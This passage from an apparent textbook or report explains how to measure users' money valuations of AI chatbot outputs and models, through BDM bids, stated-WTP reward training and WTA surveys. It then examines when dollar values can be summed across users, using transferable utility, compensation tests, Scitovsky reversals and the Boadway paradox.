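**Willingness to pay** (WTP) is the most money a user would pay to get a better output. **Willingness to accept** (WTA) is the least money they would accept to give up something they already have.

The cheapest procedure is to ask people how much they are willing to pay and accept their answers. The answers have no consequences, so users lose nothing by giving a careless or exaggerated figure. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, add that people may adjust their answers if they suspect these will influence future prices, and may name sums they could not afford.

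In the **Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism** (BDM), people state how much they value something by bidding real money for it. Suppose Caro has model A and can buy model B, which is worth $10 more to her. She names a bid, and a computer then draws a price at random between $0 and $15. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she gets B and pays the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps A and pays nothing.

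Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, which is why her best bid is exactly $10. Bidding $6 instead only makes a difference when the price falls between $6 and $10, and she then misses a purchase that would have left her better off. Bidding $14 only makes a difference when the price falls between $10 and $14, and she then pays more than B is worth to her. At no price does either bid do better than $10. In general, if an upgrade is worth v to a user who bids b, and every price from 0 to P is equally likely, the average gain is

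(v·b − b²/2) / P,

which is highest when b = v. A bid that misses the true value by d lowers the average gain by d²/(2P). For Caro, an error of $2 costs about 13 cents and an error of $4 about 53 cents. The mechanism therefore rewards honesty, but it doesn't punish small errors much.

The mechanism also works only if people understand it. In *PRISM-X*, a study of personalised chatbots by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), participants had to pass comprehension checks before they bid. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites one paper arguing that truth-telling is not always the best strategy under the mechanism, and another testing whether the mechanism fails because inexperienced people misread the rules.

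In a **take-it-or-leave-it offer**, the researcher offers each person one fixed sum to give up access to a product, and the person only has to accept or refuse. If the offer is real, the person does best to accept whenever the sum exceeds their WTA. By varying the sum at random across many people, the researcher learns what share of them would accept each amount.

| Procedure | What each user does | What the developer learns |
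|---|---|---|
| Stated WTP | Names a maximum price, with nothing at stake | A number for each user, with no check on it |
| BDM | Names a maximum price, then buys if a random price is no higher | A number for each user, and a truthful one if the user understands the rules and the sale is real |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer | Accepts or refuses one sum for giving up access | How WTA is spread across the group, but only an upper or lower limit for any one user |

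Any of the three can be hypothetical. Researchers often describe a BDM sale or an offer of compensation without carrying it out, which removes the incentive to answer truthfully.

### Two prompts and two developers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the fullest case for collecting money values when training chatbots. They begin by proving that rankings of responses cannot identify the best model.

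Suppose two models differ on only two prompts: model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better birthday message. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one prefers model 1 because the medical question matters more to them, and the other prefers model 2 because the message does. If they compare responses one prompt at a time, they produce identical data. Any training method that uses only these comparisons, however many it receives, must therefore return the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

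The proof assumes that people compare responses to one prompt at a time and make no random errors. A developer who could compare the two models as wholes would need only one ordinal choice to decide between them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that judging whole models is slow, and that a person might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok. Valuing improvements in money avoids this problem because it puts improvements on both prompts on the same scale. If correcting the medical answer is worth $100 and two stylistic improvements are worth 20 cents each, the correction is the better use of training.

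Trade-offs of this kind arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. Average performance improved, but the model ended up worse on 27% of the examples than it was at the start.

Whitfill and Slocum give three arguments against the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that choice frequencies show strength of preference. First, fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice get similar scores, because nearly everyone will prefer the improved response in both cases. Second, most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Their third argument is weaker. They found that stated values across their whole dataset had a sharper peak and thinner tails than the model's logistic curve, but that curve describes random variation in choices about a single pair and implies little about how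 values should vary across thousands of different pairs.

The two prompts resemble two users who disagree, except that a developer can decide how much the medical question matters relative to the birthday message, because both are parts of a single preference. No individual's preference determines how much Ana's gain matters relative to Ben's.

### Training on stated prices

Whitfill and Slocum replace the usual question, "which response is better?", with the most a person would pay to move from the worse response to the better one. They then choose reward scores r that minimise

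Σ (r(y′) − r(y) − w)²,

where w is the stated WTP for getting response y′ instead of y. They also adapt DPO to the same data. They prove that with unlimited data this approach selects the preferred model, provided that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that the value of an improvement does not depend on how much money the person has.

When several people price the same pair, the best fit sets the gap in scores to their average WTP. If the units in the earlier 60/40 case are dollars, the average WTP for X over Y is 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $6, or −$1.20, so the method scores Y higher even though X wins the pooled vote. For the three invented users, the method ranks the models A, C, B, as their dollar totals do.

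The dataset contains more than 25,000 judgements by five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. They priced pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One labeller put a high value on getting a full answer to a question about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. The stated value was close to zero when the choice was between two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family".

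The labellers didn't actually pay for the responses. Whitfill and Slocum call real payment the ideal, but defend stated willingness to pay with evidence from other goods that real and hypothetical answers don't differ much. The task was also unusual because labellers were pricing answers to other people's questions. Someone with no interest in data structures has to guess what a good explanation would be worth to a person who needs one. The labellers earned roughly $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses may discourage careless work, but they also reward labellers for predicting the common view instead of reporting their own.

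The most direct test of the method used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could also say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum trained on the labeller's prompt-by-prompt answers and checked whether the result favoured the model the labeller preferred.

| | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on stated WTP | 90.3% correct | 91.7% correct |
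| Trained on choices only (DPO) | 83.3% correct | 33.3% correct |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because a choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent between the models. Both methods must have earned credit for a tie in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, the WTP method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times, which is still a large advantage. The result may somewhat overstate the advantage, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. But it is good evidence that a person's stated prices contain information about their own priorities that their choices leave out. The test never traded one labeller's gain against another's loss, so it provides no evidence about whether $5 from one labeller means the same as $5 from another.

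Larger training runs gave mixed results. In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, using an existing reward model's scores as the "true" values. Training on the size of each difference in value produced an average reward 50% higher than training on its direction alone. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how much the extra information helps when it contains no error, but human labels always contain some.

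With the real labels, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | Trained on choices (DPO) | Trained on stated WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

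Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged which pairs were important and whether they differed in substance or style. The pattern fits the theory, since the WTP method loses accuracy on style in exchange for some on substance. But neither method favoured the preferred response much more than half the time, and the size of the advantage depended on a setting that limits how far training can change the model. On the first measure, the WTP method reached 65% and DPO 50% with a looser limit, but both got 34% with a tighter one. Scores on tests of factual knowledge barely differed.

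### Five labellers and one preference

Whitfill and Slocum state in a footnote that they do not face a social choice problem. They interpret the preference in their theory as the developer's own, so all five labellers are measuring the same preference. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. The remaining third is measurement error under this interpretation, but if the labellers represent users with different needs, some of it is disagreement between users that the developer has to resolve.

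This affects a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Before pooling the prices, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. They justify this with a theorem showing that two sets of scores represent the same preference over models if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and a is positive. Multiplying all of a person's scores by a constant therefore changes nothing about what that person prefers.

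The theorem applies to a single preference. Dividing five labellers' values by five different numbers changes how much each labeller's dollars count relative to the others', so it does not multiply the pooled scores by a constant. Under unit comparability, any multiplier must be the same for everyone. Here is the effect on the invented users.

| User | Standard deviation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
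|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $12.25 | 2.45 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Ben | $3.40 | 0 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| Caro | $4.08 | 0 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Sum | | 2.45 | 4.80 | 4.21 |

The models ranked A, C, B by dollar total. After rescaling, they rank B, C, A, the same order as in the majority vote. The users' preferences have not changed, but each of Ben's dollars now counts 3.6 times as much as one of Ana's.

Rescaling may still have been sensible for this dataset. Some labellers gave their values in dollars, while others gave them relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so the raw numbers were not all in the same unit. A labeller who types 50 where another types 5 may also be using the numbers differently, or may care ten times as much, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Whitfill and Slocum recommend money partly because its scale "offers a natural calibration across labelers". Dividing each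 labeller's values by their spread discards that calibration and instead assumes that every labeller's preferences are equally strong overall.

The theorem does allow rescaling the entire WTP dataset by one factor, which leaves the labellers' relative weights unchanged. Whitfill and Slocum do this later in the same paper to make the two training methods comparable.

### Comparing bids within and between people

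If money measures how much people value an output, those who rate it highly should bid more. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, tested this with 117 American AI users recruited online. Participants rated four anonymous models' answers to requests for an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and travel advice, then picked a model and bid between $0 and $15 for premium access to it.

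Karim explained the BDM mechanism to the participants and described a $15 bonus they could pay from, but never carried out the sales. He acknowledges that the bids are therefore hypothetical or at best weakly incentivised. The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8% of participants bid nothing.

Karim estimated how the bid changed with the participant's rating of the model's prose and originality, holding clarity, tone and conciseness constant. One extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but the estimate was not statistically significant (standard error 65 cents, p = 0.43). He concludes that users expect style as standard and will not pay extra for it.

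The data support only a weaker conclusion, because the margin of error runs from about −$0.76 to +$1.79 per point, and an effect at the top of that range would be more than a quarter of the average bid. Ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness did not predict bids either, and all the ratings together explained less than 1% of the variation in bids. It is more likely that bids in this experiment mostly reflected other differences between people, such as their budgets, their attitudes to subscriptions and how they used the scale, than that users won't pay for clear answers. The bids had a standard deviation of $4.21, close to the $4.33 expected from numbers drawn at random between $0 and $15.

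Each participant made only one bid, so Karim could only compare one person's rating and bid with another's. A participant who gives a 6 and bids $4 could like the text either more or less than one who gives a 7 and bids $9. Kirk and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having every participant bid on all four models in their study. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and had each person talk to a standard model, one that received personal details in its instructions, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, and one fine-tuned to the individual. Participants then bid from $0 to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model, again without paying.

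These bids tracked people's judgements. Compared with the standard model, the average bid was 43 cents higher for the individually tuned model, 33 cents higher for the model tuned on pooled ratings and 22 cents lower for the one with personal instructions. The models ranked in the same order when participants rated them on a 100-point scale. In 72.3% of cases, the model that a participant rated highest was also the one they bid most for, the closest match between any two measures in the study.

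Combining users' preferences requires comparing how much each person values different options and how strongly different people feel. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that hypothetical bids are more useful for the first comparison than for the second.

Karim's results also include a real example of the conflict between votes and dollars. More participants chose Gemini than Grok (35% against 31%), but those who chose Grok bid more, $8.10 on average against $6.50. The Grok group's bids therefore total roughly $290, and the Gemini group's roughly $270. With about 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The totals also don't measure how much each person would have lost by getting the other model, which a developer choosing between the two would need to know.

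Karim found a few significant links between style and bids in subgroups, including a premium of $3.77 per point among those who chose ChatGPT. That subgroup had only about 20 people, and he tested several other subgroups, so the result needs replication.

Experiments can have people bid real money to use AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gave every participant the same sum and let them bid part of it for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. These bids largely measure how much each person expected the tool to help them earn the reward. An experiment would have to offer a warmer tone for sale to find out what someone would pay for it.

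### The price of giving AI up

Surveys of entire populations concern a much larger change. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use generative AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for money. Each respondent saw one hypothetical offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable responses.

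The economists fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount:

P(accept p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β·ln p)))

The median WTA, the amount at which the curve reaches 50%, was about $11 a month. The mean was $124.50 a month, calculated as the area under the opposite curve, which shows the share who would refuse each amount. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a total value of $172 billion a year. In the previous survey, in July 2025, the mean was $98 and the total was $116 billion. The paper gives the 2025 median as about $3.40 in some places and $2.27 in others.

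The mean is nearly 11 times the median because a minority reported very large losses. Twelve percent refused even $500. The economists cap each loss at $500, the largest amount they offered, and call this conservative. Counted at $500 each, the losses of that 12% contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. Counting everybody's loss as the median would reduce the total from $172 billion to about $16 billion.

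The total also depends heavily on the cap. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.4, so refusals decline very slowly as the offer rises. If the curve continued beyond $500, a cap of $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion. With no cap, the mean would be infinite. Real losses are finite, but the survey provides no data on amounts above $500, where much of the total may lie.

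Adding up users' dollar values raises this problem on a smaller scale. Unlike a vote, a sum of dollar values doesn't limit each person's influence unless someone sets a cap. When only a few people have strong preferences, the decision may depend on where the developer sets that cap.

A company also can't use the survey to choose between models. The average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and losing one is a much smaller loss than losing them all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is consistent with many people being able to switch without losing much. To decide whether to retire a model, a company would have to ask users about that model, with the alternatives still available.

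### Stated money and real money

Economists measure the effect of leaving out payment by dividing what people say they would pay for a good by what they pay when the payment is real. A ratio above 1 means that people overstate, which is called **hypothetical bias**. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios from 28 studies of willingness to pay. The median was 1.35, but a few very large ratios, up to 25, raised the mean to 2.60. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods and found that, across 115 comparisons from 47 papers, stated values exceeded real ones by an average of 21%.

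Whitfill and Slocum defend unpaid labels by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, which gives them some support, particularly for small amounts. But a survey of AI users has no real purchases to compare with the stated values, so researchers can't tell from its results whether respondents exaggerated.

If everyone exaggerated by 21%, the order of the totals would stay the same, so a developer comparing models could ignore the exaggeration. Uneven exaggeration is a bigger problem because it can change the order. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount stated. One of their statistical models predicts almost no bias at $10, but a ratio of stated to actual value of 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Schmidt and Bijmolt also report more bias for more valuable products.

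Suppose the invented users only stated their values, and the same pattern applied to them. Ana's $30 for model A would correspond to about $16 in real money and her $15 for C to about $12, while Ben's and Caro's smaller amounts would hardly change. The totals would then be $16 for A, $18 for B and $23 for C, so A would fall from first place to last. This is only an illustration, because the ratios compare averages across studies, not individuals. But if strong preferences shrink more than weak ones when real money is involved, hypothetical values exaggerate the differences in strength that a developer wants to measure.

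Asking in a different way may reduce the bias, but the meta-analyses differ on which way is better. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred willingness to pay from choices among products with several features. These two kinds of choice task overlap only partly, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

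### Paying to gain and being paid to lose

Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) usually differ a lot, though they should be close for a small purchase if people think of both as the price of the same thing. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) compared studies that measured both for the same good. On average, people asked for 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods, and smaller when people had experience valuing the good or when the method rewarded honest answers. It did not disappear with better methods, so hypothetical questions are not the only cause.

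Part of the gap may come from **loss aversion**, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* reports an average of 1.955 across 607 estimates, which means a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain. This could explain a ratio of about 2 if people don't also experience paying as a loss.

Researchers find the gap in survey data when they ask one random group what they would pay for something and another what they would accept to give it up. A study that includes only one of these questions cannot detect it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only for WTA because they considered it the appropriate measure for something people already have. Their $124.50 therefore doesn't measure what the average user would pay for a month of access.

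The gap means that a developer's answer can depend on which model users already have. Suppose the invented users' dollar values are what they would pay for an improvement, and each would demand twice as much to give one up. If the company now runs B, Ana would pay $30 to change to A, but Ben and Caro would want $36 in total to accept it. If the company runs A, Ben and Caro would pay only $18 in total to change to B, and Ana would want $60. In both cases the losers would demand more than the winners would pay, so the company keeps the model it has. If each user demanded only 1.5 times as much, the company would change from B to A, because Ben and Caro would want $27, which is less than Ana would pay.

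If OpenAI had tried to put a price on retiring GPT-4o, it could have asked users how much money they would accept for losing the model, which implies that the model is theirs, or how much they would pay to keep it, which implies that it is the company's. The same people would probably have given much smaller figures in answer to the second question. To choose between the questions, OpenAI would have had to decide who was entitled to the existing model, and a survey of how much people value it can't settle that.

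## When dollar values can be added across users

Suppose the company has measured exactly what Ana, Ben and Caro would pay for each model. Model A still has the largest total ($30, against $26 for C and $18 for B), but two of the three users prefer B. Whether the total is a good reason to choose A depends on how much a dollar is worth to each user and on whether anyone actually pays or receives money.

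### Why the largest sum is efficient

A user has **quasi-linear utility** if their utility equals the value of the outcome plus money:

uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + mᵢ,

where x is the model the company runs, vᵢ(x) is what that model is worth to user i in dollars, and mᵢ is the money the user has for everything else. An extra dollar always adds 1 to utility, however rich the user is and whichever model is running. The most a user would pay to replace model y with model x is then vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y), which is also the least they would accept to go without the change.

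Economists call an outcome **efficient** if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. When utility is quasi-linear and users can pay one another freely, only the model with the largest sum of values is efficient. To see why, suppose the company runs y, but the total for x is larger by S. The company could switch to x and give each of the n users a payment of

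tᵢ = vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x) + S/n,

where a negative number means that the user pays. The first two terms cancel the user's gain or loss from the switch, and the last gives everyone an equal share of the surplus. The payments add up to zero, so the users can finance them among themselves, and each ends up better off by S/n. Model y was therefore not efficient.

If x has the largest sum, no such improvement exists. Total utility is the sum of the values plus the total amount of money, and payments between users cannot change that amount. Nobody can then gain unless somebody else loses. (If the models cost different amounts to run, the company should subtract each model's cost from its total first.)

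For the invented users, the surplus from replacing B with A is $12.

| User | Change in value from B to A | Payment received | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +$30 | −$26 | $4 |
| Ben | −$8 | +$12 | $4 |
| Caro | −$10 | +$14 | $4 |

The users don't have to share the surplus equally. Ana could pay Ben $8 and Caro $10, which would leave them no worse off than under B, and keep the remaining $12. She could also outbid them if the company were running C, because she would gain $15 from A while Ben and Caro would lose $11 between them. Ben and Caro could not buy B back from her, since they would pay at most $18 and she would want at least $30. But if the company switches from B to A and nobody pays anything, Ana gains $30, Ben loses $8 and Caro loses $10.

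### What the argument requires

This argument relies on **transferable utility**. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) defines this as being able to choose a numerical scale for each person's preferences so that, at any given prices and total income, everyone's utilities add up to the same total in every efficient outcome. In each of these outcomes, one unit less for Ana allows exactly one unit more for someone else.

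The argument depends on four conditions, one of which is that all the users value and can transfer the same good, usually money. Under quasi-linear utility, such a good supplies a common unit because giving any person t more units of it raises that person's utility by exactly t (Caradonna and Raines, 2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*).

There must also be no wealth effects, meaning that becoming richer or poorer does not change what an outcome is worth to someone. If Ana valued A less after paying $26, the sum would depend on who had already paid whom. Users also need enough money to make the payments. The formula allows mᵢ to fall below zero, but a real user with $50 cannot pay $500, however much they want the model.

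Finally, someone must be able to arrange the payments. A company could raise Ana's subscription by $26 and cut Ben's and Caro's by $12 and $14, but it would need to know what each of them gains or loses. If it asked, users who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Economists have designed payments that remove this incentive, such as Clarke payments, which charge people for the effect of their reports on others.

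### Possible gains, total wellbeing and fairness

If utility is transferable, payments could make everyone better off with the model that has the largest sum of dollar values than with any other model. People often also conclude from the largest sum that this model produces the most wellbeing and that it is the fair choice, but transferable utility supports neither conclusion.

Chiappori and Gugl point out that transferable utility is a property of people's rankings. It holds if some choice of numbers makes the utilities add up in the right way, but this doesn't mean those numbers measure wellbeing. Suppose a dollar does a third as much for Ana's wellbeing as for Ben's or Caro's. Dividing her numbers by three, as in the earlier table, gives model A the smallest sum. Ana would still accept the same bargains, but without payments, model A would produce the least wellbeing despite having the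 largest dollar total.

The conclusion about payments still holds after this change. If the company replaces B with A and the users make the payments in the table, wellbeing rises by 4 for Ben, 4 for Caro and about 1.3 for Ana, counting a dollar to Ben as 1. All three gain, however much a dollar adds to each person's wellbeing. Caradonna and Raines likewise do not claim that the common units in their own theory reflect people's "literal felicities".

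An efficient outcome also isn't necessarily fair. Model A is efficient whether Ana keeps the whole $12 surplus, Ben and Caro take all of it, or Ana pays them nothing. These outcomes differ only in who has the money, and under quasi-linear utility any division of it is efficient.

### The potential compensation test

The **potential compensation test** counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually do. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, traces the test to an argument about the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws. The economist Roy Harrod wrote in 1938 that one could call the community's gain larger than the landlords' loss only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, the kind of comparison Robbins rejected. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no comparison was necessary, because the winners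 could more than compensate the losers.

Kaldor's test can avoid comparing wellbeing because the hypothetical payments are transfers of goods or money, not of utility, as Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. John Hicks proposed a similar test in 1940 that starts from the losers' side, in which a change passes if the losers could not have paid the winners to give it up. The economists Glick and Lozada, who criticise the use of both tests in law, restate them in terms of willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

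| Test | A change passes if |
|---|---|
| Kaldor | The winners would pay more to get the change than the losers would accept to put up with it |
| Hicks | The winners would want more to forgo the change than the losers would pay to prevent it |

Under quasi-linear utility, the amount people would pay equals the amount they would accept, so the two tests always agree. If these amounts differ, the tests can conflict. Glick and Lozada prove that a change passes one test exactly when the reverse change fails the other.

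The tests conflict in the earlier case where each user demanded twice as much to give up a model as they would pay to get it. Whichever model the company was running, the losers from a switch wanted more than the winners would pay, so switching from B to A and switching from A to B both fail Kaldor's test. Both switches therefore pass Hicks's test, and a company that used it would switch back and forth forever.

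Hicks's test is also flawed because, as Glick and Lozada show, a change can pass it even when the starting point is already efficient, so no set of payments could make everyone better off.

### Scitovsky reversals

The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that Kaldor's test can also approve both a change and its reverse. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman.

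| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mr 1 | 2 units of wheat | 1 unit of wheat |
| Ms 2 | 1 unit of cotton | 2 units of cotton |

Both people prefer one unit of each good to two units of either. After the change, Ms 2 could give Mr 1 a unit of cotton. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would be no worse off than before, so the change passes the test. But reversing the change also passes. Mr 1 could then give Ms 2 one of his two units of wheat, leaving him with one unit and her with one of each.

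Coleman concluded that the test is useless for making decisions. Just and colleagues think reversals are rare in practice. They point out that a reversal cannot happen if the winners actually compensate the losers. Once Ms 2 has handed over the cotton, undoing the change would make Mr 1 worse off and would no longer pass the test.

They also give a short proof that covers many cases of hypothetical payment. Each person has a WTP and a WTA for the change, both negative for losers. If the change passes Kaldor's test, total WTP is positive. If the reverse change also passes, total WTA is negative. A reversal is therefore possible only if total WTP exceeds total WTA. This cannot happen if each person's WTA is at least as large as their WTP, as is usual for **normal goods**, which people want more of as they get richer.

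The proof applies well to a company that changes its model without affecting anyone's income. If people value better answers more as they get richer, Kaldor's test may reject both a change and its reversal, but it will not approve both. But a model can also affect what its users earn, and then the test can approve both a change and its reversal, even with normal goods. Suppose two freelance writers use a chatbot for paid work and for help at home, and each writer's satisfaction equals monthly income multiplied by the quality of the help at home.

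| Writer | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 × 4 = 8,000 | $10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Second | $10,000 × 1 = 10,000 | $2,000 × 4 = 8,000 |

If the company replaces D with E, the first writer could give the second $1,000. Their satisfaction would then be 9,000 and 12,000, so both would be better off than with D. If the company starts with E, the second writer could pay the first $1,000 to accept D, and both would again be better off. Both changes pass the test, even though each writer would pay more for better help as their income rises.

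Just and colleagues recognise that reversals can occur with normal goods when each of two technologies is better than the other at something. They argue that the problem usually disappears because governments can adjust projects in small steps and choose the best combination. This argument is less convincing for a company that has two finished models and no option in between.

### Boadway's result

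A company could try to apply Kaldor's test by adding up **compensating variations**. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money one would have to take from them after a change to return them to their original utility. It is positive for winners and negative for losers. When the change also affects prices, a positive sum doesn't prove that the winners could compensate the losers.

The best-known counterexample is the Boadway paradox. Moving wealth from one person to another produces nothing new, and it cannot make everyone better off if the starting point is efficient. Yet the sum of compensating variations in such a case is never negative and is generally positive, according to *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2022).

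A hypothetical example shows where the false gain comes from. One person has 10 computing credits and $10, and their satisfaction equals credits multiplied by dollars. Another person has $40 and no use for credits. Someone then moves $30 from the second person to the first.

| First person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | 10 | 10 |
| Cash | $10 | $40 |
| Satisfaction | 100 | 400 |
| Market price of a credit | $1 | $4 |

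The market price is the one at which the first person wants to keep exactly 10 credits. It rises because someone with more cash will pay more for a credit. At the new price, the first person's cash and credits are worth $80 in total. They could reach their old satisfaction of 100 with 5 credits and $20 in cash, worth $40 in total. Their compensating variation is the difference, $40. The second person's is −$30, so the sum is $10.

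That $10 does not exist, because to give up $40 and still have $20, the first person would have to sell five credits at $4 each, and the only possible buyer doesn't want any. Johansson and Kriström resolve the paradox by calculating the sum in a "compensated equilibrium", which uses the prices that would hold if everyone had received or made the compensating payments. In the example, the first person would return the $30, the price of a credit would fall back to $1, and the sum would be zero.

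Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that when transfers are feasible, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for everyone to be able to gain. *The Use of the Compensation Principle in Evaluating the Efficiency Costs* reaches a similar conclusion about taxes and finds that the correct test uses a weighted average, which can depend on who bears the costs. This problem doesn't arise when a company chooses between models at fixed prices, but it could if the decision also changed what users pay for subscriptions or computing power.

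### Weaker conditions for transferable utility

Quasi-linear utility rules out all wealth effects, which is more than transferable utility requires. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the exact condition for markets in goods that people consume separately. Apart from some technical requirements, utility is transferable if and only if the most utility that person i can get from income m at prices p has the form

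Vᵢ = a(p)·m + bᵢ(p),

with the same a(p) for everyone. Economists call this the Gorman polar form. People may buy more of something as they get richer, but an extra dollar must change everybody's purchases in the same way. Moving a dollar between people then leaves total demand and prices unchanged, so the Boadway paradox cannot arise.

Chiappori and Gugl extend the condition to groups that share some goods, such as a family that shares a house. Users who share one model are in a similar position. If money is the only good they hold separately, the condition is

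uᵢ = α(x)·mᵢ + βᵢ(x).

The value of a dollar, α(x), may depend on which model the company runs, but it must be the same for every user. The two writers don't meet this condition, because an extra dollar adds 4 to the first writer's satisfaction and 1 to the second's with model D, but 1 to the first's and 4 to the second's with model E.

The condition allows some wealth effects. Suppose B helped all three invented users shop better than A did, so that each dollar of income went 0.01% further. That would add about $20 to what Ana would pay for B, $4 to Caro's figure and $2.50 to Ben's. Ana, the richest, would gain the most, and B's total would rise to $44.50, above A's $30. But the extra $26.50 depends only on the users' combined income of $265,000, so dividing that income differently among them would change their individual values but not the total.

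A company that only wants to know which model is efficient can rely on a slightly weaker condition than transferable utility (TU). Chiappori and Gugl construct a case in which people would devote the same fraction of the group's income to the shared good but spend the rest differently. The efficient amount of the shared good doesn't depend on how they split their income, even though utility isn't transferable. Gugl and Leroux call this kind of situation "Almost TU".

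Even the weaker conditions require people to be very similar in some respects. Chiappori and Gugl see this as the main drawback of assuming transferable utility. In a standard model of consumer demand they examine, many of the numbers describing people's tastes must be the same for everyone. Blackorby and Donaldson argue that reversals and inconsistent rankings can be ruled out only if people have almost identical preferences of a particular type, a condition "that is not satisfied in real economies".

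Chiappori and Gugl suggest testing the condition on purchases by checking whether spending on each private good rises linearly with a person's budget, with the same slope for everyone. A chatbot company could similarly check whether the amount users would pay for one model over another rises with income, and at the same rate for all of them. Billing records that show only who subscribes would not be enough for this test.

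### Payments nobody makes

If Ana pays Ben $12 and Caro $14, all three have a reason to agree to A, and nobody needs to compare their wellbeing. If she pays nothing, Ben and Caro lose $18 of value between them, and the fact that she could have paid doesn't help them. A company that still prefers A is comparing the three users' wellbeing, which Kaldor hoped to avoid.

Glick and Lozada illustrate this with wealthy drivers and poor pedestrians who want the right of way at a crossing. If they could bargain, the drivers would probably buy it. A judge who applies the potential compensation test therefore gives it to the drivers for free, and the pedestrians lose both the right of way and the money they would have received for it. A surcharge for Ana's favourite model has the same problem if the company keeps the money.

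Zerbe and Scott defend adding up costs and benefits without compensating the losers each time. They argue that if a government consistently adopts every project with positive net benefits, nearly everyone is likely to gain overall. Suppose the company makes 100 decisions like the choice of A over B, and chance determines which of the invented users is in Ana's position each time. Each user gains $4 per decision on average, or $400 in total, and has only about a 2% chance of ending up worse off.

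The defence fails if the same person keeps winning. If Ana benefited from all 100 decisions, she would gain $3,000 while Ben lost $800 and Caro lost $1,000. Her income is eight times Ben's, so her dollar values may well be larger on most questions. A company that relies on this defence should track each user's or group's gains and losses over many decisions, because a positive total for each decision does not show that each user's gains and losses even out.

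### Small differences and high stakes

The conditions for adding dollar values are most plausible when users choose between slightly different chatbot answers. The sums in the invented example are tiny compared with the users' incomes. Even if the value of a model rose in proportion to income, paying $26 would lower Ana's $30 value for A by less than half a cent, and receiving $12 would raise Ben's $8 value for B by about the same amount. Wealth effects this small can't change the order of the models, and all three users can afford the payments.

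| Condition | Slightly better style or convenience | Medical, legal or work-critical help |
|---|---|---|
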